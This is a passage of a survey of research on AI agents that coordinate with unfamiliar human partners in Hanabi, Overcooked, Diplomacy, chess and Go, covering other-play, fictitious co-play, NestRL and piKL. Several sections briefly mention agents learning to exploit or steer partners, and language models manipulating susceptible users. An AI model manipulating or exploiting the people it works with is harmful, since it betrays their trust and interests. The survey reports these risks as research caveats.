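*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 241 people and eight agents, again found that the team's score only weakly predicted which agents people liked. Several measures taken without any human players predicted preferences better, including how varied the agent's actions were and how often it made moves that look irrational, such as discarding a card that was playable according to the information it had. A designer who wants people to accept an agent can't rely on the score alone, even in a game where a high score is the players' only goal.

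### Unknown symmetries and competing solutions

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. In Hanabi the list is obvious, but finding the symmetries of a complex game can take an impractical amount of computation. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) instead learn a broader set from experience. An expected return symmetry is a renaming that turns any optimal self-play policy into another optimal one, even if the renaming changes the rules of the game. To find such renamings in Hanabi, they train several self-play agents, freeze them and swap pairs of their actions. For each swap, they train a matching change in what the agents observe, so that the altered agents still score well. Other-play then uses the renamings that best preserve the score instead of the known symmetries.

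In Hanabi, agents trained with 11 learned symmetries averaged 21.64 points when paired with independently trained partners. Agents trained with all 120 colour symmetries averaged 8.61, and plain self-play agents averaged 4.02. The 8.61 average is much lower than Hu and colleagues' results because the agents used a different learning algorithm, so the choice of algorithm also matters a great deal.

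Improving play with unfamiliar partners can make play with familiar partners much worse. On one layout of a harder version of Overcooked, learned symmetries raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the score with familiar partners from about 162 to 28. Muglich and colleagues did not test either set of agents with people.

Knowing the symmetries is not always enough, because a game may have several other-play solutions that don't work together. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game in which two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. Each round, they earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. They have to make their first choice at random. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

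Both plans earn 0.5 on average. The first round averages zero. Half the time the players match, which guarantees them a reward of 1 in the second round; otherwise they toss coins again and average zero. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. Other-play has no basis for choosing between the plans, and in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate training runs learned different ones. The original proof assumed only one best solution.

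Treutlein and colleagues fix the theorem by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains many agents, scores them with the same randomly generated function and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that this is optimal but don't consider it satisfactory, since the shared function is itself an arbitrary convention that the designers must agree on in advance. A preference for simple plans, such as repeating what worked, would be more natural, and a person might follow such a rule, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of other-play. Expected return symmetries don't solve the two-lever problem either.

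### Off-belief learning and k-level reasoning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) limits what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. It starts with a fixed policy, π₀, which usually acts at random. The agent learns a new policy, π₁, that interprets all past actions as if π₀ had chosen them but expects both players to follow π₁ from now on. If a partner reveals that a card is green, the agent learns only that it is green, because a random player's choice of hint carries no further meaning. The agent still has reason to give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts.

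For a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, the procedure has exactly one solution. Independent training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, without a list of symmetries. In Hanabi, this convention-free policy scored 20.92 when paired with itself. Researchers can repeat the process with the resulting policy, π₁, in place of π₀, so that the next agent assumes its partner had sensible reasons for its past actions. Each repetition adds another level of inference.

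K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, also starts with a random player, at level 0. The agent at each later level is a best response to the one below it. Unlike an off-belief agent, the level 1 agent is trained for a partner that keeps acting at random, so it gains nothing by giving hints. When the inventors of other-play tried this method in Hanabi, level 1 scored about one point, and no agent in the first ten levels averaged more than about 10 points with itself or 7 with agents from other runs.

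Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained all the levels at once, which raised the average score with independently trained partners at level 5 from 17.17 to 22.14. Each agent's partner kept changing during training, so the agent couldn't rely on the quirks of one fixed policy. The researchers also trained one more agent as a best response to the whole set of levels.

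Cui and colleagues compared these methods using a human model trained on 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena.

| Method | With itself | With independently trained agents | With the human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |
| K-level reasoning, trained together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level reasoning with a best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

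When paired with independently trained agents, other-play did nearly as well as the alternatives, but with the human model it did only about half as well as they did. People in the earlier test had scored much higher with an other-play agent than the human model did, perhaps because they adapted to it and kept their points when they ran out of lives. All four methods scored well below their self-play level with the human model. To close that gap, researchers have also trained Hanabi agents on human games, as in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022).

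### Labels, focal points and language models

People often coordinate by using the labels that other-play ignores. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends should meet if they lost each other in New York and had not arranged a place. They can find each other if one location, a focal point, stands out to both of them. Hu and colleagues set such cues aside to study what agents can work out from the structure of a game alone. An agent working with people loses useful information if it ignores labels, but to rely on them it needs to know that its partner reads them the same way.

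Language models do use labels. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Together they earn 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they share a code, they earn 10 points by using the light. If they don't, Bob's guess earns 0 on average. Removing the wall plays the same role as the odd lever, because it guarantees them 5 points without a shared code.

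When different models played together, most pairs scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", after writing in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. In the same game, GPT-5.2 called the opposite code "the natural convention" and guessed "dog". Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. Leaving the wall in place would have been sensible if the model had a consistent code, but it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

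Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove it more often. The coding agents that Chirra and colleagues tested did much better in Overcooked, but they could watch their programs play and refine them, whereas these models had only a written description of the game.

Labels helped in some games and hurt in others. In a task where the right answer depended on how hints related to the available choices, models that chose one action at a time matched human scores. In another game, two players could do well by both choosing the lever with a slightly higher reward or both choosing the one marked with a big red arrow. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while those written by Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher reward.

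Hayler and colleagues then added a shared rule, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to the models' prompts. Under this rule, an agent should reject any signal that it could replace with a different, equivalent one, and any division of roles that the players could swap. This is close to other-play expressed in words. With the rule, models consistently removed the wall. It reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2.

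The rule helped much less when models wrote complete game-playing programs, and it sometimes made agents so cautious that they kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have formed a convention as they played. Off-belief learning has a similar weakness, because an agent that treats its partner's past actions as random can't build on a code that has just worked. Hayler and colleagues consider this caution less harmful than relying on a code that the partner doesn't share. It could be more harmful with people, who already share many conventions.

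## Fictitious co-play and diverse partner populations

Other-play changes the game so that an agent can't rely on arbitrary labels. Population-based training instead varies the agent's partners, on the theory that an agent that has practised with enough different partners will cope with a person it has never met. In Overcooked this works much better than self-play, though how well it works depends on how the partners differ.

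### From one human model to a population

Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained Overcooked agents with a single human model each, and these agents did better with people than self-play agents did. The human model was slow and made mistakes, so the agents had to learn to work around delays and errors they would never have encountered when playing with copies of themselves. But this approach needs new recordings of human play for every task, and it prepares the agent for only one model meant to imitate many different people.

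Carroll and colleagues also trained a population of three agents together, but this did not produce good partners for people either. Strouse and colleagues suggest that the population was too small, and that agents who learn together and share every reward tend to settle on the same way of playing, which leaves the population with little more variety than self-play. They used 32 agents in their own experiments with this method, which they call population play, and it did better than self-play.

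### How fictitious co-play works

Fictitious co-play (FCP), which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, begins by training 32 agents separately through self-play. The agents have the same learning algorithm and network design and differ only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. The researchers keep three checkpoints, or saved copies of the agent, from each run: the untrained network, the copy that came closest to half of the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners in total.

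In the second stage, they freeze all 96 partners and train one new agent, which meets a randomly chosen partner in each episode. If ρ₁ to ρ₉₆ are the partners' policies and J is the shared reward, the new agent looks for

max (1/96) Σ J(π, ρₖ),

which makes it a best response to the population as a whole.

The seeds provide different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, for example, some runs may learn to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. The checkpoints provide different levels of skill, from a cook who moves at random to an expert, and require no extra training. The partners are frozen and can't learn to accommodate the new agent, so it has to do all the adjusting.

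Strouse and colleagues trained some versions of the agent without the earlier checkpoints, and others with partners that had four different network designs, to find out which kind of variety mattered. The table gives average deliveries per episode across five kitchens. The human model in the first row imitates games that none of the agents trained on.

| Test partner | FCP | FCP, finished partners only | FCP, varied networks | FCP, finished partners only, varied networks |
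|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints cut deliveries with the human model by more than half. An agent trained only with experts could barely serve a soup when its partner was unhelpful. Varying the network design recovered part of the loss but added nothing when the earlier checkpoints were included.

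The number of seeds mattered less. Paired with the human model, the agent averaged 8.4 deliveries after training with the checkpoints of four self-play agents, 9.1 with eight, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Four seeds with checkpoints did much better than 32 seeds without them, so in these kitchens training with partners of different skill seems to have helped more than training with partners who had different conventions.

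### Fictitious co-play with people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute episodes with agents from every training method and earned ten cents for each dish served. After every second episode, they said which of their last two partners they preferred.

Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with agents trained by self-play, by population play or with a human model. People also preferred the FCP agent to each of the others, although the preference over the agent trained with a human model was only just significant (p = 0.047), and in two of the kitchens people sometimes preferred another partner. People clearly preferred the agent trained with a human model to the population-play agent, even though they delivered about as many dishes with each.

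The FCP agent's movement and pot use in the recordings may explain why it did well. In four of the five kitchens, it spent more time moving than the other agents, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used its preferred pot 55.5% of the time, close to how evenly people used the pots, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. One participant wrote that some partners knew to move around them, while others stayed stuck until the participant got out of the way.

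Strouse and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the agent's policy will fit its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare, and does not rule out training for a harmful goal. They suggest using data on human preferences to fine-tune agents and filter out bad ones before release. The problem hardly arises in Overcooked, where the players share a reward, but in a game where their rewards differ, the same procedure would reward the agent for exploiting any weakness that was common enough in the population. The method also does nothing to keep the agent's behaviour close to human behaviour, unlike piKL, which penalizes departure from a human model.

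### What diversity has to mean

Thirty-two seeds produce 32 ways of playing, but these may not differ from each other in the ways that people do. A half-trained network and a human beginner can earn the same score while making different mistakes. Adding more seeds may not fix this, as the lever game showed.

Some researchers therefore reward the population directly for being diverse. Lupu and colleagues proposed one such method, trajectory diversity, in 2021. It adds a bonus to the usual reward for playing differently from the other members, and it measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For n policies π₁ to πₙ with average π̄, this is

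JSD = (1/n) Σ D(πᵢ‖π̄),

the average KL divergence from each policy to the average policy. Take one driver who always keeps left and another who always keeps right. Their average policy is a coin toss, and each of them is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, away from it, so their diversity is 0.69. Two drivers who both keep left have a diversity of zero. Trajectory diversity applies this measure to whole sequences of play. According to Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Hanabi agents that trained with such a population did better with unfamiliar partners than self-play agents did.

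Maximum-entropy population training (MEP) instead rewards the entropy of the average policy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The two measures are closely related, since

entropy of π̄ = average entropy of the πᵢ + JSD.

A population can therefore earn the bonus because its members do different things or because each member is unpredictable. The driver who keeps left and the driver who keeps right earn a bonus of 0.69, and so do two drivers who each pick a side by tossing a coin. The first pair scores higher only on the task reward, because each of its drivers does well with a copy of itself.

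Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that agents can differ statistically without having different strategies. For example, two cooks can take different routes to the same pot while following the same plan. Other methods therefore train agents to score well with themselves and badly with each other, which pushes them towards incompatible conventions. But an agent can also score badly with another by sabotaging the game, and practising with saboteurs is poor preparation for working with people. A later method, CoMeDi, includes extra training to discourage sabotage.

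### GAMMA: a model that generates partners

Liang and colleagues' own method, GAMMA, generates new partners instead of choosing from a fixed list. They first collect games, either from a simulated population or from people, and train two networks on them. An encoder q compresses a game g into a short list of numbers, z, that describes how the player behaved. A decoder p then predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Together they maximize

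Σ ln p(aₜ | z, history) − β D(q(z | g)‖N(0, I)),

averaged over the games and over codes z drawn from the encoder. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, weighted by β, keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a code drawn at random from that distribution should also produce a plausible player. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning with a freshly drawn partner in each episode, and some of these partners blend styles that never occurred together in the data.

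Human-adaptive GAMMA uses a small set of human games to steer this process. The researchers encode the games, average the codes and sample new partners near that average. They also fine-tune the decoder on the same games.

They tested nine kinds of agent with 80 people recruited online, in two of the harder kitchens. In the Counter Circuit, cooks can walk around a loop or pass ingredients across a counter. The Multi-strategy Counter adds a choice between onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives average team rewards.

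| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| FCP population with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| CoMeDi population with GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| MEP population with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human model | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Human data with GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| MEP population and human data, human-adaptive GAMMA | 91.1 | 93.1 |

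Adding GAMMA to the same source of data significantly improved scores in six of eight comparisons. The exceptions were the MEP population in the Counter Circuit and the human data in the Multi-strategy Counter, where the average fell. Human-adaptive GAMMA had the highest score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it gained 60% and 43% over the strongest competing methods, but the scores in their table give gains of about 20% and 9%, and the 9% gain is not statistically significant.

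The agent trained with a human model scored more than twice as high as the FCP agent in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. Liang and colleagues built their FCP population from only eight self-play agents, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. When Strouse and colleagues cut their population from 32 to eight, their agent made only about 14% fewer deliveries with the human model. The choice of kitchens probably matters too. A few human games may help more where there are many workable strategies and self-play finds only some of them.

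GAMMA can't make up for a strategy that is missing from its data. The CoMeDi population never learned to make tomato soup, because pairing an onion cook with a tomato cook could put the game in a state from which neither could recover. The partners that GAMMA generated from this population didn't make tomato soup either, and the agents trained with each set of partners did badly with people.

### Partners with human limits

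Simmons and colleagues base the diversity of their partner population on the limits of human reactions and perception. Their game is a version of Lunar Lander in which two players land a spacecraft together. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

Each simulated partner has its own typical delays, which the researchers took from studies of human performance: 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees, 60 to 80 to press a key, and 120 to 150 to recover before it can act again. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt, with a threshold based on Weber's law, under which people notice a change only if it is a large enough fraction of the original value. The partners learn to fly under these limits, and their mistakes come from trying to do well while being slow, as a person's might.

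As a check, 20 people played ten games each on their own. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, compared with 1.62 for the constrained partners and 6.12 for ordinary agents. The constrained partners were closer to people on 15 of the 22 features measured. However, they differed much less from one another than people did in how long they held the main engine, so they reproduced a typical human delay better than the range of human styles.

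No one has yet played alongside the agents trained with these partners, but a study with 100 people is planned. The new agent did about as well as an FCP agent with simulated partners that neither had trained with. Of the four kinds of agent, only the new one scored higher with other kinds of partners than with partners like those it had trained with, but its training partners were also the hardest for every agent to work with. The case for this method therefore still depends on how humanlike its partners appear.

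### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

All these agents train in the same kitchens where they later play with people. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen too, drawing on 6,000 computer-generated layouts. Their program records the agent's score with each partner in each kitchen and repeats low-scoring combinations more often. Earlier methods of this kind chose kitchens by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. The researchers found that choosing by low scores worked better when the players shared a reward, though it can waste time on kitchens that are too hard to learn from.

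Twenty students then played with the agents in five kitchens that the agents had never seen. In four kitchens, the new agent did better than three agents trained with other curricula, but it didn't in the hardest one. The researchers didn't compare it with FCP. They trained it with frozen earlier versions of itself, which they acknowledge don't cover a diverse range of strategies. Their results are therefore mainly evidence that varied kitchens help an agent work with people in unfamiliar ones.

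### Suiting every partner or identifying each one

An agent can do well with a varied population by using one policy that suits the population on average, or by identifying its partner and adapting. Suppose a driving game lasts ten rounds, each worth one point if both players keep to the same side, and 60% of partners always keep left while the others always keep right. An agent with no memory does best by always keeping left, which earns 10 points with most partners, none with the rest and 6 on average. An agent with memory can keep left in the first round, see what its partner does and copy it from then on, which earns 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 points on average.

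If a safe choice works with every partner, as the odd lever does, an agent can always take it without learning about its partner or adapting.

FCP allows for both. Its agents have memory, so they could work out which way a partner is going around the ring, but their training rewards only a high average score. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) warn in *NestRL* that an agent trained with diverse partners may learn a policy that works tolerably with all of them, or even one that ignores the partner. The FCP agent's balanced use of the two pots fits either explanation, because the agent might have been following its partner's choices or just using whichever pot was free. A participant in Liang and colleagues' study thought one agent had learned to leave onions on the counter by watching the participant do it, but the agent may have done this with everyone.

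Giving an agent an explicit description of its partner can encourage it to adapt. Liang and colleagues tried giving their agent the code z, which it would have to infer from a real person's play. The agent learned faster at first, but its performance fell with further training because it had overfitted to the encoder. They left this version out of the main experiment, so people never played with it.

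Another way is to give the agent a small set of skills to switch between. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, train a manager network that observes the game and picks one of five or six skills, while a second network chooses the individual moves. The skills tend to collapse into one if the only reward is for soup, so the second network also receives a bonus equal to the KL divergence between its behaviour under the current skill and its average behaviour across skills. This makes the skills distinct, and the manager learns which one suits its partner's play.

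The researchers report that, in a study of 24 people, participants scored higher with this agent than with an earlier hierarchical agent in all five kitchens, for example 118 points against 80 in the cramped room. The human study didn't include FCP, though the new agent did better than FCP with simulated partners. The same researchers' *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a different way of learning skills and reports results for 19 people. After rounding, the human scores for both the new and the earlier agent are identical in the two papers, although the methods and the numbers of participants differ. The two sets of scores shouldn't count as independent results, and the match makes it hard to know how much weight to give either.

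Whether an agent adapts to its partners also affects which exploits it can gain from. For example, a trick might gain 10 points with partners who fall for it and lose 2 points with those who don't. An agent that treats all partners alike gains on average only if more than one in six falls for the trick. An agent that can tell partners apart may gain even if only one in a hundred does, by using the trick only on that partner, much as some language models have learned to manipulate only susceptible users. Training with a more varied population can make a rare exploit not worth using for a fixed agent, but an adaptive agent may learn when to use it.

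### Partners who adapt in return

The partners in an FCP population don't learn, whereas people change how they play as they get to know the agent. If both sides try to accommodate each other, they can end up like two people in a corridor who keep stepping the same way. Training two adaptive agents together exposes each to a partner that adjusts, but it brings back private conventions. Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents this way in a version of Overcooked where both cooks must choose the same one of three recipes without talking. The agents succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with others.

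NestRL, their alternative, trains agents in levels. The partners at level 0 are fixed policies. Agents at level 1 train with several of these partners and learn to adapt to them. The researchers then freeze the level 1 agents and train the final agent, at level 2, with them. This is similar to k-level reasoning in Hanabi, but NestRL uses the levels to produce partners that respond to what the agent does. Since every agent trains with frozen partners, no two agents can invent a code together.

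Biswas and colleagues prove that no private signalling convention can emerge under this scheme if the level 0 policies contain none and a single policy can be a best response to every partner it trains with. The second condition is demanding, and it fails in the ten-round driving game, where even the best agent has to guess in the first round. In the cooking game, an agent can often wait to see what its partner does without losing much, so the condition is closer to holding.

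NestRL's level 2 agent completed the task with new adaptive partners 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with fixed partners. Five other network designs also improved under nested training, and three of them outperformed NestRL's own by varying margins, so the benefit came from the training scheme rather than a particular network.

Agents at different levels also learned different roles. Level 1 agents usually waited for their partner to commit to a recipe and then followed. The level 2 agent trained with these partners and learned to commit first, which it did in about 80% of episodes. In 84% of those, the partner adopted its recipe. When its partner could make only some of the recipes, it learned to test the partner by picking up an ingredient and watching the response.

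Twenty-five people played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two rounds with PACE, an earlier method also designed to identify its partner. They completed 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Success rose during a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. This rise is better evidence of adaptation than an average score, although some of it may have come from people learning to follow the agent. Participants also rated NestRL as more adaptive and felt less rushed with it.

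The level 2 agent does well partly by steering its partner towards the recipe it has chosen. This is harmless when every recipe is worth the same to both players. If the agent preferred one recipe and the person another, the same training would reward the agent for committing first so that the person had to go along with its choice. Biswas and colleagues have not yet tried NestRL in such mixed-motive games, but list them as future work.

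## Staying close to human play: the piKL method

Training with a varied population prepares an agent for different partners, but the agent may still act in ways that no person would. The piKL method limits this directly by penalizing the agent for departing from a model of human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* because existing methods produced agents that played like people or played well, but rarely both.

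### Imitation is weak and search is unlike people

Before piKL, the most accurate predictions of human moves in chess and Go came from behavioural cloning, but the cloned agents played worse than the people they imitated. One example is Maia, a set of chess models from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020). Each model learned from online games between players in one band of Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. The model for players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to play clearly below the level of a 1950 player, except in very fast games. People have little time to plan in those games, which suggests that the model lacks planning. Jacob and colleagues add, in the 2022 conference version of their paper, that imitation sometimes leads to blunders.

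Programs that search through possible continuations have the opposite problem. Jacob and colleagues measured how often a program's preferred move was the one a person had played. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, matched professionals' moves between 35% and 43% of the time, depending on the version, while a cloned model matched 57.8%. In Diplomacy, the self-play agent DORA matched only 29.1% of human orders. A version that began self-play from a human-trained network matched 37.8%, so starting there does not keep an agent human-like unless something in its training keeps it close to human play.

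Making a strong program weaker doesn't make it human-like either. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of the chess program Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. The stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones, so limiting the search did not reproduce weaker players' mistakes.

### The penalty and its solution

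A piKL agent maximizes its expected reward u minus a penalty for its distance from the anchor policy τ, which is the human model:

U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π‖τ).

For a single decision, let Q(a) be the expected reward from taking action a. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/τ(a)].

A small increase in π(a) raises the reward at the rate Q(a) and the penalty at the rate λ(ln [π(a)/τ(a)] + 1). At the best policy, the difference between the two must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving some probability from one action to another. Therefore Q(a) − λ ln [π(a)/τ(a)] is constant, and solving for π(a) gives

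π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its sum over all actions so that the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value. If one action's value exceeds another's by λ, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. An action that the human model never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

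Suppose people choose among three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the actions are worth 0.10, 0.14 and 0.20, so the least popular action is the best.

| Regularization strength | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected reward | Distance from people, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.115 | 0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.124 | 0.05 |
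| λ = 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.987 | 0.199 | 2.90 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 3.00 |

At λ = 0.1, the agent still usually does what people do, and it gets about a tenth of the possible improvement in reward. At λ = 0.01, it almost always takes an action that people choose one time in twenty. If every reward were ten times larger, λ would have to be ten times larger to produce the same policies, so values of λ from different games are not directly comparable.

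### piKL-hedge

In Diplomacy, everyone moves at once, so the value of an action depends on what the other players are about to do. Their best actions depend in turn on what the agent will do. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL-hedge, handles this by simulating the same decision many times before the agent acts. It adds the penalty to an older algorithm called hedge, and works as follows:

1. The program computes a policy for every player, using that player's anchor policy and the average reward that each of the player's actions has earned so far.
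2. It draws one action for each player from these policies.
3. For each player, it works out what every available action would have earned against the actions just drawn for the others, and updates the averages.
4. After repeating these steps many times, it averages the agent's policies from all the rounds. The agent draws its real action from this average.

In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the policy in round t is

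πₜ(a) ∝ exp{[Qₜ₋₁(a) + λ ln τ(a)] / (κₜ₋₁ + λ)},

where Qₜ₋₁(a) is the average reward for action a up to the previous round. The number κ keeps the early policies from reacting too strongly to a few draws, and it shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Once κ is negligible, the formula reduces to the solution for a single decision. With λ = 0, it is ordinary hedge.

The driving game shows how the anchor can select a convention. Suppose both drivers use piKL, and the human model keeps right nine times in ten. At λ = 0.2, the regularized game has only one equilibrium, in which each driver keeps right about 99.9% of the time. If both drivers tried to keep left, the anchor would make each of them sometimes keep right. That would make keeping left less rewarding for the other, until both mostly kept right. At λ = 0.1, the anchor's effect is too small for this, and there is a second equilibrium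 in which both almost always keep left. The algorithm would probably still find the human convention, because the anchor favours it from the first round.

### Two guarantees that pull in opposite directions

Jacob and colleagues prove two theorems about the averaged policy, π̄. The first limits its distance from the anchor. Let W be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. After T rounds,

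D(π̄‖τ) ≤ (R/T + W)/λ,

where R is the player's regret, meaning how much more it would have earned, after penalties, by using the best single policy in every round. Regret grows only about as fast as the logarithm of T, so R/T approaches zero and the limit approaches W/λ. The player could always have copied the anchor, which would have cost nothing in penalties and at most W per round in lost reward. If the average penalty had been greater than W, copying would have been the better choice.

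This limit is often loose. In the example with three actions, W is 0.10, so the limit is 1 nat at λ = 0.1, while the actual distance is 0.05. At λ = 0.01, the limit is 10 nats, although no policy in that example can be more than 3 nats from the anchor. So the theorem guarantees human-like play only when λ is fairly large compared with the rewards at stake.

The second theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games. When both players use piKL-hedge, their averaged policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty, in which neither player could gain more than λβ by switching to another policy. Here β is ln(1/τ(a)) for the action with the lowest probability under the human models. If that probability is 0.05, β is about 3, so a player could gain at most 0.30 when λ = 0.1 and 0.03 when λ = 0.01.

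Lowering λ strengthens the second guarantee and weakens the first. The original proofs also require the algorithm to learn slowly enough, but Bakhtin and colleagues later derived a bound on regret that holds at any constant learning rate. Neither paper's equilibrium guarantee extends to seven-player Diplomacy, so how well piKL plays there has to be tested by experiment.

### Quantal response equilibrium

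If the anchor gives every action the same probability, τ drops out of the solution, leaving π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/λ). When all players follow this rule, each responding to what the others actually do, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this idea in 1995 to model people who make mistakes, but make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a Nash equilibrium in which each player also gets a reward for unpredictability, measured by entropy. This amounts to the piKL penalty with a uniform anchor, because a policy's distance from the uniform policy over n actions is ln n minus its entropy.

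piKL generalizes this model by adding habits to mistakes. A quantal response model has no reason to favour either side of the road, while a human anchor does. The penalty can also make learning more stable. Sokota and colleagues prove that their own algorithm, which likewise pulls policies towards a fixed one, converges exponentially fast in two-player zero-sum games. Simple learning methods without such a pull can go round in circles in these games.

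### Tree search as implicit regularization

Chess and Go players take turns and can see the whole board, so Jacob and colleagues didn't need piKL-hedge for these games. They used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the superhuman program AlphaZero, and gave it a human model in place of a policy learned in self-play. The program explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

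Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

Here Q(a) is the current estimate of the move's value, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move from that position, and N is the total for all moves. The second term directs the search towards moves that people often play and that it has not yet tried much. The constant c sets the weight of this term. When the search ends, the probability of each move is its share of the visits, n(a)/N.

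This procedure contains no explicit penalty, but Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it behaves as if it did. The visit shares approximate the policy that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(τ‖π),

with λ roughly equal to c/√N. (Jacob and colleagues print a plus sign before the penalty, which appears to be a slip.) The regularization weakens as the search gets longer, because the program has better estimates of the moves' values and relies less on the human model. With 50 visits and c = 2, λ is about 0.3.

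The divergence here runs from the human model to the agent, the opposite direction from piKL-hedge. The exact solution is π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example, this gives 0.54, 0.28 and 0.17 at λ = 0.1, close to the piKL policy. At λ = 0.01, it gives 0.07, 0.04 and 0.89, so the agent still takes people's favourite action 7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a piKL agent. The tree-search penalty is large when the agent gives up an action people often take, whereas piKL mainly penalizes taking actions that people rarely choose. Jacob and colleagues chose the piKL penalty mainly because it made the theory and programming easier, and did not find that the exact form mattered much in their applications.

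### Results in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues measured how well their agents predicted human moves and played against other programs. They did not test the agents against people.

In chess, they added search to three Maia models, and prediction improved most for the strongest players. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100, from 52.4% to 52.9% at 1500, and from 53.2% to 54.3% at 1900. In Go, they trained a human model on about 73,000 professional games, and search raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. The table gives results for the 1900 chess model and the Go model with 50 visits per move. The win rates are from games against the same model without search, with draws counting as half a win.

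| Setting | Chess accuracy | Chess win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
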